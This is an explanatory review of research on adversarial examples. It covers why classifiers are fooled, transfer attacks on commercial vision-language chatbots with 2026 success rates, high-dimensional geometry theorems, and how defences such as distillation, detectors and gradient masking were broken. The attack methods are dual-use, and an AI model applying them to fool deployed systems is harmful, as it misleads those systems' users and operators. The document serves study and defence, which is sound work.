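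Ilyas and colleagues ran their main experiment on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. For each training image, they chose a class at random, made small changes to the image until an ordinary model put it in that class, and changed the label to match. A picture that plainly showed a dog might now be labeled "cat", so to a person the new training set looked mislabeled. They then trained a new model on this set and tested it on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

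The model got 63.3% right, compared with 95.3% after normal training and 10% for guessing. In a harder version, the new label depended on the old one. For example, every dog was labelled a cat. A model that learned the visible shapes would call real dogs cats and get nearly everything wrong, but the actual model still got 43.7% right. The perturbations must have contained information that also helps to recognise ordinary photographs.

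This gives a more specific reason for transfer, since models trained on similar data are likely to pick up the same non-robust features. Ilyas and colleagues tested the idea with five network designs. The designs that learned most from the relabelled images were also fooled most often by adversarial examples made for the original model. Ilyas and colleagues accepted that there may be other causes, and cited Preetum Nakkiran, who had constructed adversarial examples that do not use such features.

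Li, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features*, challenged the claim that non-robust features are generally useful. They tested robust and non-robust features in methods that learn from images without labels, such as filling in hidden parts of a picture. Robust features remained useful but non-robust ones did poorly, and Li and colleagues concluded that non-robust features are shortcuts specific to one way of training. They also found that models trained without labels on robust features were still largely open to attack, so removing non-robust features may not be enough. These findings limit how far the 2019 account extends, but its relabelling result still holds for classifiers that learn from labels.

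Researchers still disagree about the cause. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, attribute much of the problem to *superposition*, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions, so changing one feature interferes with others. *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?* (2026) connects this account to the one based on non-robust features. In an experiment on artificial data, where the experimenters knew which features were robust, training against attacks made the network drop exactly the non-robust ones, leaving it fewer features to store.

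If Ilyas and colleagues are even partly right, a developer cannot remove the weakness the way they would fix a programming error, because the patterns that attackers exploit also contribute to the model's accuracy on ordinary images.

### Through a camera

In all these experiments the attacker controls the exact numbers that reach the model, which isn't possible for an attacker who has to show something to a camera. *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016) tested whether perturbations still work through a camera. It used adversarial examples made for an Inception classifier trained on ImageNet, and showed them to the same classifier through a phone camera. The classifier still misclassified a large fraction of them, although the attack made no allowance for the camera.

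The experimenters photographed printouts without carefully controlling the lighting or angle, according to the review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019). Another review, *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), adds that such printed examples seem to work only near the camera and under small changes of light, distance and angle. *Adversarial Examples* (2017) reports that perturbations made in one step survived photography better than the stronger ones refined over many steps, presumably because the camera blurs away finer adjustments.

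The experiment shows that an attacker doesn't need direct access to the pixels. It is weaker evidence that the attack would fool a car approaching a sign at speed, from a changing distance and in uncontrolled light.

### Do real attackers need small changes?

Gilmer and colleagues objected that attackers outside the laboratory rarely have a reason to keep a change invisible. For example, some researchers had suggested that a driver might subtly alter a number plate to avoid traffic fines. Gilmer and colleagues replied that a clear spray that makes the plate unreadable in photographs would work better, because a person reviewing the photograph could not read the plate either.

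Gilmer and colleagues also showed that a defence against small changes may offer little protection once the attacker can make large ones. The digit classifier that failed after a median of six random lines had been trained to withstand changes of up to 0.3 to each pixel. When they were free to change the background by any amount, but not the digit, its accuracy fell to 0%.

Carlini and colleagues agreed that robustness to small changes does not imply security against realistic attackers, but they defended it as a minimum test. They argued that a model that fails this test will almost certainly fail against realistic attackers too. *RobustBench* (2020), a public ranking of defences, likewise calls robustness to small changes necessary but not sufficient. The argument holds for attackers who can upload a file, since they can make any change, including a small one. It is weaker for an intruder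 who has to stand in front of a camera and cannot set individual pixels.

Goodfellow, an author of both papers, disagreed with his co-authors on the 2018 paper, who held that a model which is wrong on a larger volume of possible inputs should be easier to attack. He answered that the volume mostly doesn't matter, because an attacker cares whether errors are easy to find, whether different models share them and whether they can be repeated. For example, the fast gradient sign method picks out a set of inputs with zero volume, yet for most undefended models that set very probably contains an error.

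### Vision-language models in 2026

Chatbots that accept pictures usually pass them through an image encoder, a network that turns the picture into numbers for the language model to use. Several encoders are public, so attackers can use them as substitutes for a chatbot's own encoder. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) reports the most extensive recent test of this approach.

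The researchers began with 1,000 pairs of images, each a source picture and an unrelated target picture. Over 300 small steps, they altered each source so that five public models would represent it much like the target. No pixel value could change by more than 16 on the 0-to-255 scale. At each step they also varied the brightness and colour balance, so that the result would depend less on the details of any one model. They then asked commercial models, whose weights they could not see, to describe the altered picture in at most 25 words. An attack counted as a success if GPT-4o judged a model's description of the altered picture sufficiently similar to that model's description of the target.

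In August 2026 they compared their method with two earlier ones, M-Attack-v2 and MPCAttack. The figures are attack success rates over the 1,000 pairs.

| Model attacked | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | Jia and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
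| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The method's inventors made these measurements themselves, relying on another model's judgement. The permitted change is also far larger than the barely measurable change to the panda. But the task is harder, because the attacker has to put a chosen subject into the description without any access to the model. Newer models were not consistently safer. The method succeeded against Claude Opus 4.8 in 82.2% of cases and against its successor in 75.6%, but its success rate against Google's Flash models rose from 77.6% on version 3.5 to 81.2% on version 3.7.

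Applying simple processing to the picture before it reaches the model helped somewhat. On a smaller set of 100 pairs, tested on six slightly older commercial models, the attack's average success rate fell from 85.5% to 80.3% with JPEG compression and to 60.5% with a filter that smooths neighbouring pixels. The best of six such defences lowered it to 58.7%. Jia and colleagues don't mention redesigning the attack for each defence, so an attacker who did might succeed more often.

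The attacks also work on the standard browser versions of chatbots. *Where Can We Fool the Model's Mind?* (2026) shows examples from three companies' chatbots, which described an altered image of a panda as a dog and one of a pizza as a scene with elephants. These examples were selected, so they do not show how often the attacks succeed.

Other recent results favour the defender. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is less effective against commercial models than against open ones, because the commercial models differ more from the public substitutes. In *On Success and Simplicity* (2026), small models from the GPT-5 series resisted transferred attacks better than small models from the GPT-4.1 series. Open models vary widely too. *Breaking the weakest link to evade vision language models* (2026) ran one targeted attack on several of them. The attack succeeded more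 than 45% of the time against Granite-Vision at the larger bounds, but only about 2% of the time against Phi-3.5-Vision at any bound. It would take an attack designed for Phi-3.5-Vision to show whether that model is harder to fool in general or only with this method.

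## The theorems on high-dimensional space and their test on real images

Researchers found that ordinary image classifiers had an adversarial example close to almost every picture they tried. The cause could be a fault in how people build and train these networks, which better methods might remove. It could also be the geometry of image space, in which case every classifier would share the weakness and no defence could remove it. From 2018, several groups tried to prove that this geometry makes adversarial examples inevitable.

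The proofs treat an image of n numbers as a point in a space with n dimensions. The length of a perturbation is the distance between the original image and the perturbed one. A classifier divides the space into regions, one for each label.

### Why most points lie near any large region

If a flat plane cuts a globe of radius 1 through its equator, exactly 10% of the globe's surface lies within 0.1 of the plane. This share grows with the number of dimensions. On a sphere of radius 1 in n dimensions, the squares of a point's n coordinates add up to 1. Each square is therefore 1/n on average, so a typical coordinate is about 1/√n in size. A point's distance from the plane is the size of one of its coordinates. With 500 dimensions, a typical distance is about 0.045, and about 97% of the surface lies within 0.1 of the plane.

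Now suppose that someone paints the southern half of the sphere red. Almost every point in the north lies just above the equator, so a short step takes it into the red. The mathematician Paul Lévy showed that rearranging the paint does not help. Any red region that covers half the sphere has at least as much of the surface within a given distance as the southern half does. Mathematicians call this *concentration of measure*: in many high-dimensional spaces, nearly all points lie close to any set that fills half the space. ("Measure" is their general word for area, volume or probability.)

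A much smaller red region has nearly the same effect. Suppose the paint covers 1% of the sphere, in a cap around the north pole. On a globe, the cap ends at 78.5° north, about the latitude of Svalbard. On a sphere in 500 dimensions, it reaches down to 6° north, because so little of the surface is further north.

| Dimensions | Surface within 0.1 of the equatorial plane | Latitude where a 1% polar cap ends |
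|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10% | 78.5° |
| 500 | 97% | 6.0° |
| 3,072 (colour image, 32 by 32) | over 99.999% | 2.4° |
| 150,528 (colour image, 224 by 224) | over 99.999% | 0.3° |

If the red points are the inputs that a classifier gets wrong, the classifier is right 99% of the time, but a typical input still lies near the equator, a short distance from an error. Errors that formed any pattern other than a cap would be at least as close to the average input.

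### Two spheres and a network that passed every test

*The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, 2018), better known as *Adversarial Spheres*, tested this on an artificial task. The inputs are points on two spheres in 500 dimensions, one inside the other, with radii of 1 and 1.3. The classifier must decide which sphere a point is on. With these spheres, unlike with photographs, the experimenters know the right answer for every input and can generate as many test cases as they like.

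They trained an ordinary neural network on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million more, and it made no mistakes. They then attacked it with projected gradient descent, moving each point only along its own sphere so that the correct answer could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random points on the inner sphere, while the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

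The theorem in the paper limits how far away the errors can be. For any classifier, whatever its design, the average distance from a point on the inner sphere to the nearest error is at most about

z / √n

where z depends on the error rate. It is the number of standard deviations that a normally distributed quantity exceeds with that probability: 2.33 for an error rate of 1%, and 5.2 for one in 10 million. With n = 500, the limit is 0.10 in the first case and 0.23 in the second. Extra distance is expensive. To double the limit from 0.10, a developer would have to cut the error rate from 1% to about one in 600,000.

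Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs on varying amounts of data. The distances they measured were always close to this limit, so hardly any other arrangement of the same number of errors would have made the networks safer.

One of the designs was simple enough that its errors could be traced to their source. It squares 500 coordinates, multiplies each square by a learned coefficient, adds up the results and classifies the point as on the inner sphere if the total is below 1. It is right on every point if all the coefficients are between 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, this network also made no errors in 20 million tests, yet more than 300 of its 500 coefficients were outside the correct range. A random point's length is spread over all 500 directions, so coefficients that are too large make up for others that are too small. An attacker moves the point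 towards the directions with the worst coefficients, so that the other coefficients no longer offset them.

Ordinary training could even create such errors. When the researchers started this network with 500 correct coefficients and then trained it, its average loss fell, but after 1,000 steps the attack could find errors again.

The theorem assumes that the classifier makes some errors, but a classifier can avoid them all on this task. The same simple design, trained on 50 million points, got every coefficient right and had no adversarial examples. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) claims a near-perfect result from a modest amount of data. In many dimensions, two random points on the inner sphere are almost always about 1.41 apart, two on the outer sphere about 1.84, and one from each about 1.64. A program that links any two points closer than a cutoff slightly above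 1.41 will therefore connect the points on the inner sphere and leave every outer point on its own. The method depends on a cutoff that suits these particular spheres, and nobody knows a similar rule for photographs.

### A bound for any image classifier

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are Adversarial Examples Inevitable?*, extended the argument from spheres to images. If every value in an image is scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the image is a point in an n-dimensional cube with sides of length 1. Take a random image from one class, such as cats. Let P be the probability that the classifier either gets this image wrong already or gives a different label to some other point of the cube within a distance ε. Then

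P ≥ 1 − U · exp(−πε²) / (2πε)

The overall length of the perturbation is at most ε. U is the class's highest density anywhere in the cube, relative to images spread evenly over the whole cube. U = 1 means that the class is spread evenly, and U = 100 means that its density reaches 100 times that of an even spread. The theorem assumes that U is finite, that the classifier labels every point in the cube, and that it gives this class's label to at most half of the volume. The published statement has −2πε² in the exponent. Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues corrected this to −πε², which is what the proof supports, in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026).

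The proof uses concentration of measure. Because the points with other labels fill at least half of the cube, nearly all of the cube lies within ε of them. The remaining volume is at most exp(−πε²) / (2πε), and only the images in it are safe. Since the class's density never exceeds U, the share of its images that are safe is at most U times that bound.

With U = 1 and ε = 1, exp(−π)/(2π) is 0.0069, so at least 99.3% of the class is either misclassified or within a distance of 1 of another label. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. A change of length 1 spread evenly over them alters each by 1/388, or about two thirds of one grey level on the 0-to-255 scale. The formula does not contain n, so the attacker can spread the same total change more thinly in a larger image. It also applies to a classifier that makes no errors, because any move into another label's region counts.

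A related bound covers attackers who can change only a few values, but by any amount. With U = 1, altering 893 of the 150,528 values is enough for 99% of images. The guarantee is much weaker when the limit is on the largest change to any one value, as in most research. At the usual limit of 8 grey levels, the formula gives a negative number even with U = 1, so it guarantees nothing. Shafahi and colleagues note that some regions of the cube have almost as few neighbours as the formula allows, so the weakness does not come only from the proof.

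The bound depends heavily on U. A class with U = 1 consists of coloured static, with every value random and independent of its neighbours. If a class is instead spread evenly over the darker half of the range for each value, it fills 2^−150,528 of the cube, so U is 2^150,528. The formula then guarantees nothing until the attacker can change each value by about 120 grey levels, which would ruin the picture. Photographs probably fill far less of the cube than that, because neighbouring pixels tend to be similar.

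Shafahi and colleagues were aware of this and called the question in their title "ill-posed", since the answer depends on the data, the attacker and how one measures a change. Other inevitability theorems have similar conditions. One by Fawzi and colleagues, also from 2018, applies to images that a smooth function generates from normally distributed random numbers. Researchers have to measure whether any of these conditions hold for photographs.

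### What errors on noisy images imply

One way around the problem is to study inputs whose distribution the tester knows exactly. In *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) took an image that a classifier gets right and made copies with Gaussian noise, adding to each value a separate random amount drawn from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. They asked what the classifier's error rate on these copies implies about the distance from the original image to the nearest error.

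For a linear classifier, the answer is exact. The boundary between two labels is flat, so only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across. That part is a single normally distributed number with standard deviation σ, however many dimensions there are. If the classifier gets 1% of the noisy copies wrong, the boundary must be 2.33σ away, because a normally distributed quantity exceeds 2.33 standard deviations 1% of the time. In general, the distance d to the nearest error is

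d = z · σ

with z as before. The noise as a whole is far longer than this, because it has a part of similar size in each of the n directions. Its typical length is σ√n, or 388σ for a 224 by 224 colour image. The classifier therefore gets 99% of random changes of length 388σ right, while an attacker can fool it with a change about 167 times shorter.

If σ is 0.1, the noise typically moves each value by about 25 grey levels, which is easy to see. The nearest error is 0.23 away, or about 0.15 of a grey level per value. The linear explanation of adversarial examples gives the same √n advantage, but here it follows from an error rate that a developer can measure without running an attack. Reducing that error rate from 1% to one in a million only about doubles the distance to the boundary, from 2.33σ to 4.75σ.

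Neural networks are not linear, so Ford and colleagues checked the formula on several networks trained on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For each test image, they found the noise level at which the network had a 1% error rate, then used projected gradient descent to search for the nearest error. For most images, the distance to this error was close to the linear prediction. The largest deviation was in a CIFAR-10 network trained on adversarial examples as well as ordinary images (*adversarial training*), where errors were further away than predicted.

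Individual images can differ more from the formula's prediction. With noise of σ = 0.08, an ImageNet network classified one picture of a panda as a miniature poodle 0.1% of the time. The formula predicted that the nearest image classified as a miniature poodle would be 0.246 away, and an attack found one at 0.189. An untargeted attack found an image classified as an indri (a kind of lemur) only 0.024 away.

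A theorem about the noisy copies holds for any classifier, not only linear ones. For a given error rate under noise, the typical noisy copy is furthest from an error when the errors fill everything on one side of a flat boundary. If that boundary would lie zσ from the original image, then for any classifier with the same error rate, at least half of the noisy copies lie within zσ of an error. Ford and colleagues measured five networks, and all were close to this limit. Keeping the typical copy at σ = 0.1 a distance of 1 from any error would require z = 10, which means an error rate below one in 10^23, too low for any test to confirm.

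This theorem has the most secure assumptions of all the theorems, because the tester makes the noise. But it covers only noisy copies of a photograph. For the clean photograph, the distance of 2.33σ is a prediction that happened to fit the networks Ford and colleagues tested, and another network might do better. They concluded that the networks' error rate on noisy images is enough to explain adversarial examples, without any strange property of neural networks. They also recommended that anyone proposing a defence report how it performs on noisy images.

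### How much of the weakness geometry explains

In *Empirically Measuring Concentration* (2019), Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues tested the geometric explanation directly on photographs. If a classifier is wrong on 5% of images, the share of images that an attacker can push into an error depends on where those errors are. The share is smallest when the errors have the fewest other images nearby, and no classifier with the same error rate can be less vulnerable than that.

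Nobody can check every possible placement of the error region, so the researchers searched for a good one. They grouped similar images into clusters, drew boxes around the densest clusters and treated everything outside the boxes as the error region. They then widened this region by the size of the permitted perturbation and counted the test images inside it.

They compared the result with the robustly trained networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, a leading defence at the time.

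| Images and limit per value | Errors without attack: network | Errors under attack: network | Errors without attack: best region found | Errors under attack: best region found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits, 0.3 of the full range | 1.2% | 10.7% | 1.4% | 8.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 8 grey levels | 12.7% | 53.0% | 14.2% | 29.2% |

On the digits, the network was already close to the best error region the search found. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, the estimated floor accounts for at most 29 of the 53 percentage points, so the remaining errors must have some other cause. A better search might lower the floor. However, Mahloujifar and colleagues warned that training a network to make errors only in such a region might be very difficult or even impossible.

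Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023), in *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, asked what properties images must have for a robust classifier to exist. They began by observing that people recognise objects reliably despite small changes, which suggests that the inevitability theorems, as they stand, do not apply to natural images.

They proved that robustness requires at least one class to occupy a tiny part of the space. Suppose that the images lie in a ball of radius 1 and that a classifier, under perturbations of length up to ε, fails on no more than a share δ of inputs. Then some class must have all but a share δ of its images in a region with a volume of at most

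C · exp(−nε)

where C is the volume of the space that the classifier gives that label. The region's volume must therefore shrink exponentially as the number of dimensions grows.

Two classes might occupy the same tiny region, so a tiny volume is not enough to guarantee a robust classifier. Pal and colleagues therefore added a condition on the space between classes. Suppose all but a share δ of each class lies in its own region, and no more than a share γ of any class comes within 2ε of another class's region. Then a classifier exists that fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under attack. If the regions are fully separate, this classifier gives each class's label to everything within ε of that class's region.

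Their example again uses a sphere. One class lies entirely within 0.1 of a chosen point, and its density grows without limit towards that point. The other class is spread evenly over the rest of the sphere. In many dimensions, nearly all of the second class lies far from the point, near the equator, so a single flat cut at the edge of the first class is a robust classifier. An attacker limited to a distance of 0.01 could move only the outermost tenth of the first class across the cut. This does not conflict with the result of Shafahi and colleagues, because U is infinite here and their bound therefore gives no guarantee.

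The proof shows that a robust classifier exists under these conditions, but it gives no general way to train one. Pal and colleagues call a class "concentrated" if it fills a tiny volume. This is easy to confuse with concentration of measure, which has almost the opposite consequence for defenders. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues use *localised* instead.

### Do larger images make attacks easier?

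In a study published in June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues measured how localised real image classes are and tested whether attacks get easier as images get larger. Earlier studies had mostly compared small pictures of digits with large photographs of other things. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues shrank the same high-resolution images to several sizes, so that only the resolution changed. They used three collections: vegetable seeds, dishes of food, and AI-generated pictures that the classifier had to match to one of ten image generators.

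To measure localisation, the researchers fitted a box around all the images of a class, lined up with the main directions in which those images vary. They then computed

λ = −ln(volume of the box) / n

A larger λ means a more localised class. The typical side of the box has length e^−λ, where 1 is the full range of a value. For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 by 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 by 96, so the typical side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. The average λ also rose from 0.82 to 2.27 for food and from 1.28 to 2.70 for the generated pictures.

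At these values, the bound of Shafahi and colleagues is too weak to apply to realistic attacks. A class that fits in such a box has a density of at least e^(λn) somewhere, so the bound guarantees adversarial examples only if the mean squared change per value exceeds roughly λ/π. That threshold corresponds to a change of about 129 grey levels per value at λ = 0.80 and about 245, almost the whole range, at λ = 2.91. Typical attacks in the study needed changes of between 0.25 and about 2.5 grey levels per value.

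The rise in λ may be partly an artefact of the method, which needs more images than there are dimensions. The seed collection has only 300 photographs per class, so the researchers made about 100 altered copies of each, using changes such as flipping, rotating and cropping. Images of 96 by 96 pixels have 27,648 dimensions, and there are barely more copies than that, so the box is probably too thin in many directions. But even at 32 by 32 pixels, the measured λ would have to be hundreds of times too high for the bound to apply to changes of the size that real attacks use.

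If the theorem were the only reason for adversarial examples, increasingly localised classes might have been safe. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues attacked 192 networks, with and without defences, covering four designs, four image sizes and three image collections. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per pixel value needed to fool it on 90% of the images it had classified correctly. This figure generally fell as the images grew. For the most robust network at each size, it fell about sixfold on the food images between 64 and 400 pixels a side, and more than twentyfold on the generated images.

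A perturbation can change each value less without being shorter overall, because a larger image has more values to change. Multiplying the mean squared change by n gives the total squared distance. The table lists this total for two adversarially trained networks, EfficientNet and ResNet50, on the seed photographs.

| Pixels per side | Values (n) | EfficientNet: mean squared change (millionths) | EfficientNet: total squared distance | ResNet50: mean squared change (millionths) | ResNet50: total squared distance |
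|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 12,288 | 667 | 8.2 | 242 | 3.0 |
| 128 | 49,152 | 68 | 3.3 | 100 | 4.9 |
| 256 | 196,608 | 47 | 9.2 | 74 | 14.5 |
| 400 | 480,000 | 22 | 10.5 | 43 | 20.7 |

For EfficientNet, the mean squared change fell by a factor of 30, which means the typical change per value fell from about 6.6 grey levels to 1.2. The total squared distance stayed between 8 and 11, except for a dip at 128 pixels. For ResNet50, the total distance was longer in the larger images. Attacks on the seed classifiers therefore got easier only in that each pixel had to change less. This still matters in practice, because a change of one grey level is much harder to see than a change of seven.

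On the generated pictures, the result depended on the network. As the pictures grew from 64 to 400 pixels, the total squared distance fell from 0.63 to 0.11 for the adversarially trained ResNet50, so attacks on it needed less change both in total and per value. For the adversarially trained EfficientNet, the total rose from 0.43 to 0.72. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that the change per value may fall more when a classifier relies on weak cues, as one that tells image generators apart presumably does.

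Targeting an attack at a label that fills only a thousandth of the cube adds at most about 1.5 to the distance in the theorem, whatever the number of dimensions, although this result has the same weakness as the original bound. In the experiments on seeds, targeted attacks needed on average 3.8 times the mean squared change of untargeted ones at 64 pixels and 2.3 times at 400. On the generated pictures, the ratio ended at 3.9, slightly higher than it began.

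### Why training might miss a robust classifier

Shafahi and colleagues use a simple argument to suggest that higher resolution does not by itself make images easier to attack. If a picture of a digit is enlarged by replacing each pixel with a block of identical pixels, a classifier can average each block back into one pixel and classify the result as it would the original. Averaging never increases the mean squared change, so an attacker has to change the pixels of the large picture at least as much, on average, as those of the small one. The best possible classifier is therefore at least as robust, per pixel, on the large pictures as on the small ones.

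Their experiments showed that ordinary training does not find this solution. Networks trained in the usual way on enlarged digits were far easier to fool than those trained on the originals. With adversarial training, networks could withstand perturbations twice as long each time the picture's side length doubled, as the argument predicts. Shafahi and colleagues also compared digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 photographs, which have 3,072. The photographs were much easier to attack, so the variety of the images seems to matter more than the number of dimensions.

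The averaging argument also applies to the 2026 results. A developer could shrink a 256-pixel seed photograph to 64 pixels by averaging and pass it to the 64-pixel EfficientNet. An attacker would then need a mean squared change of roughly 667 millionths, compared with 47 millionths for the network trained at 256 pixels. This follows from the argument, but neither group tested it. The developer would lose some accuracy on ordinary images, since the networks for smaller images were typically less accurate.

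Bortolussi and Sanguinetti (2018), in *Intrinsic Geometric Vulnerability of High-Dimensional Artificial Intelligence*, offer a possible reason why training goes wrong. If real images vary in only a few of the available directions, the training examples determine the classifier's behaviour along those directions and leave it almost unconstrained in the others. Its behaviour in the others is close to random, and with tens of thousands of such directions, the boundary is likely to pass close to the data in at least one. On this account, localisation makes a robust classifier possible but also leaves ordinary training without the information needed to find one.

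Bortolussi and Sanguinetti present this as an intuitive argument, not a proof. It is probably incomplete. The relabelling experiment by Ilyas and colleagues showed that some of the patterns attackers exploit help to classify ordinary photographs, so they cannot all be random leftovers.

The theorems prove that adversarial examples are unavoidable when inputs are spread widely enough through a high-dimensional space, as static and noisy copies of images are. They do not prove it for photographs, whose classes appear to fill far too little of the space. No one has shown that photographs meet the conditions for a robust classifier either, because Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues found it generally intractable to measure how well separated real image classes are. All of these results concern whether an error exists near an image, but an attacker still has to find it. Shafahi and colleagues pointed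 out that a defence could in principle work by making that search too hard, even if every image has errors close to it.

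## Published defences that were broken on re-examination

Between 2016 and 2020, four re-examinations covered 33 published defences, and modified attacks defeated or weakened 31 of them. The defences had seemed to make errors too hard to find because the standard attacks of the time failed against them.

### Defensive distillation

Nicolas Papernot and colleagues proposed one of the first, defensive distillation, in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* (2015). It changes how a classifier turns its raw scores into probabilities. If z_i is the raw score for label i, then

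probability of label i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

where the sum runs over all the labels. T, called the temperature, is normally 1, and a higher value makes the probabilities more even. The developer trains a first network at a high temperature, such as 100, and records its probabilities for every training image, for example 80% for a 7 and 20% for a 1. A second network then learns to reproduce these probabilities, also at a temperature of 100, and the developer deploys it at a temperature of 1. The softer labels were supposed to make the second network less sensitive to small changes.

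The first tests of defensive distillation looked excellent. It cut the success rate of a leading attack from 95.89% to 0.45% on handwritten digits, and from 87.89% to 5.11% on a second network and dataset. A follow-up, *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (2016), reported that it also cut the success rate of the fast gradient sign method on digits from 88.03% to less than 1.5%.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, explained why defensive distillation blocked gradient-based attacks without correcting the errors they exploit. A network trained at a temperature of 100 has to make its raw scores about 100 times larger to give confident answers. The average total size of the scores rose from 5.8 to 482. Suppose there are two labels and the correct one leads by 5 points. The slope of the loss with respect to that lead is about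 e^−5, or 0.007. If the lead is 500, the slope is e^−500, or about 10^−217, which 32-bit arithmetic rounds to zero, so the attacker has no gradient to follow. But multiplying all the scores by 100 does not change which is the largest, so the network still gives wrong answers on the same inputs.

The attack in the original tests, as first described, used the raw scores directly and failed for a related reason. It gave a change in the score of a very unlikely label as much weight as a change in the score of a likely one, and larger scores made this problem worse.

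Carlini and Wagner divided the scores by 100 before computing the gradient and made two smaller changes. The attack then succeeded on 96.4% of images, altering 36 pixels on average. Against an ordinary network it succeeded on 86% and altered an average of 45 pixels, although the comparison is not quite fair because they had tuned the attack to distillation. Their *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) introduced three further attacks that always succeeded, with or without distillation.

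### How a defence can hide the slope

The survey *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* identifies distillation as an example of *gradient masking*, in which a defence hides the slope that an attack follows but does not remove the inputs that fool the model.

For example, suppose a model has a single input, x, and its score is 5 − 10x. Its answer is right when the score is above zero, so when x is below 0.5. A defender then rounds every score up to the next whole number.

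| x | Original score | Rounded score | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2.5 | 3 | right |
| 0.35 | 1.5 | 2 | right |
| 0.45 | 0.5 | 1 | right |
| 0.55 | −0.5 | 0 | wrong |

An attacker starts at 0.35 and may move by up to 0.2. On the original model, the slope is −10 everywhere, so the attacker increases x and soon passes 0.5. The rounded score has zero slope except at the edges of its steps, so an attack that follows the slope stays at 0.35 and reports failure, even though the two models are wrong on exactly the same inputs.

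An attacker can easily get round the rounding in several ways. They can compare the rounded scores at 0.35 and 0.45, which differ by 1 over a distance of 0.1, and recover the slope of −10. If they know about the rounding, they can use the original formula to choose the direction and the rounded model to check the result. Attacking a similar model without rounding, then trying the resulting input on the rounded one, would also work.

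The same reasoning applies to larger models. Gradient masking changes how the score varies between inputs, which stops one search method. An adaptive attacker can instead search with another function that has a usable slope and roughly the same errors.

### Ten detectors

Adversarial examples were proving so hard to classify correctly that several groups tried to detect and reject them instead. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, tested ten detectors from seven papers and evaded all of them. Six were much less effective than their designers believed, even against an attacker who did not know a detector was there.

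To model an attacker who knew about the detector, Carlini and Wagner often combined the classifier and the detector into a single function that could output any of the ten ordinary labels or "adversarial". They then ran a normal targeted attack towards a wrong ordinary label. Any image that received this label had fooled both the classifier and the detector.

One of the detectors was a digit classifier retrained with an extra label for adversarial examples. It caught 98.5% of attacks by someone unaware of it. An attacker with full knowledge of it succeeded every time, with perturbations only 10% larger on average than those needed without the detector. An attacker who lacked the weights and developed the attack on a substitute model still succeeded 98% of the time.

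Another detector measured patterns of variation that are almost absent from ordinary digit images. It worked on digits because those images have blank borders, which the standard attacks altered slightly. Carlini and Wagner found no detectable difference between ordinary and adversarial images on the CIFAR-10 photographs, which have no such borders. On digits, they could make adversarial images that avoided the patterns the detector measured.

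The most resistant detector runs the network many times, switching off random parts each time, and rejects an image if the answers vary too much. It caught 60% of the adversarial examples from Carlini and Wagner's first adaptive attack, so a defender who had tried only that attack might have reported a partial success. The second attack looked for a perturbation that fooled many randomised copies of the network at once, and it succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10 the perturbations had to be about five times as large as for an unprotected network, but people still could not see them. Carlini and Wagner called this detector the only one of the ten that they had not completely broken.

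### The 2018 re-examination

In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. These were all the defences there that claimed to withstand white-box attacks without offering a mathematical proof. Seven relied on masked gradients. They broke six of these seven completely and the other partly, within the limits that each defence's paper had set for the attacker.

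| Defence | Accuracy under attack, as first reported | Accuracy after re-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding: turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Image transformations, such as rebuilding a picture from patches of clean ones | over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | 32.8% | 0% |
| PixelDefend: cleans the image with a generative model | 46% | 9% |
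| Cascade adversarial training | 16% | 15% |

Thermometer encoding produces a staircase like the one above. Athalye and colleagues used the real encoding on the forward pass, to get the model's true answer, and a smooth approximation of it on the backward pass, to compute the gradient. The same method works on a defence that cleans an image before classifying it. The cleaned image looks much like the original, so the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning step left the image unchanged.

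Randomised defences hide the gradient in another way, because the gradient from one random draw is a poor guide to the next. The designers of random resizing had dismissed an attack over a large number of random choices as "computationally impossible". Athalye and colleagues reduced accuracy to zero by averaging the gradient over a sample of draws at each step. They counted an attack as successful only if the model was wrong in all ten repeated trials.

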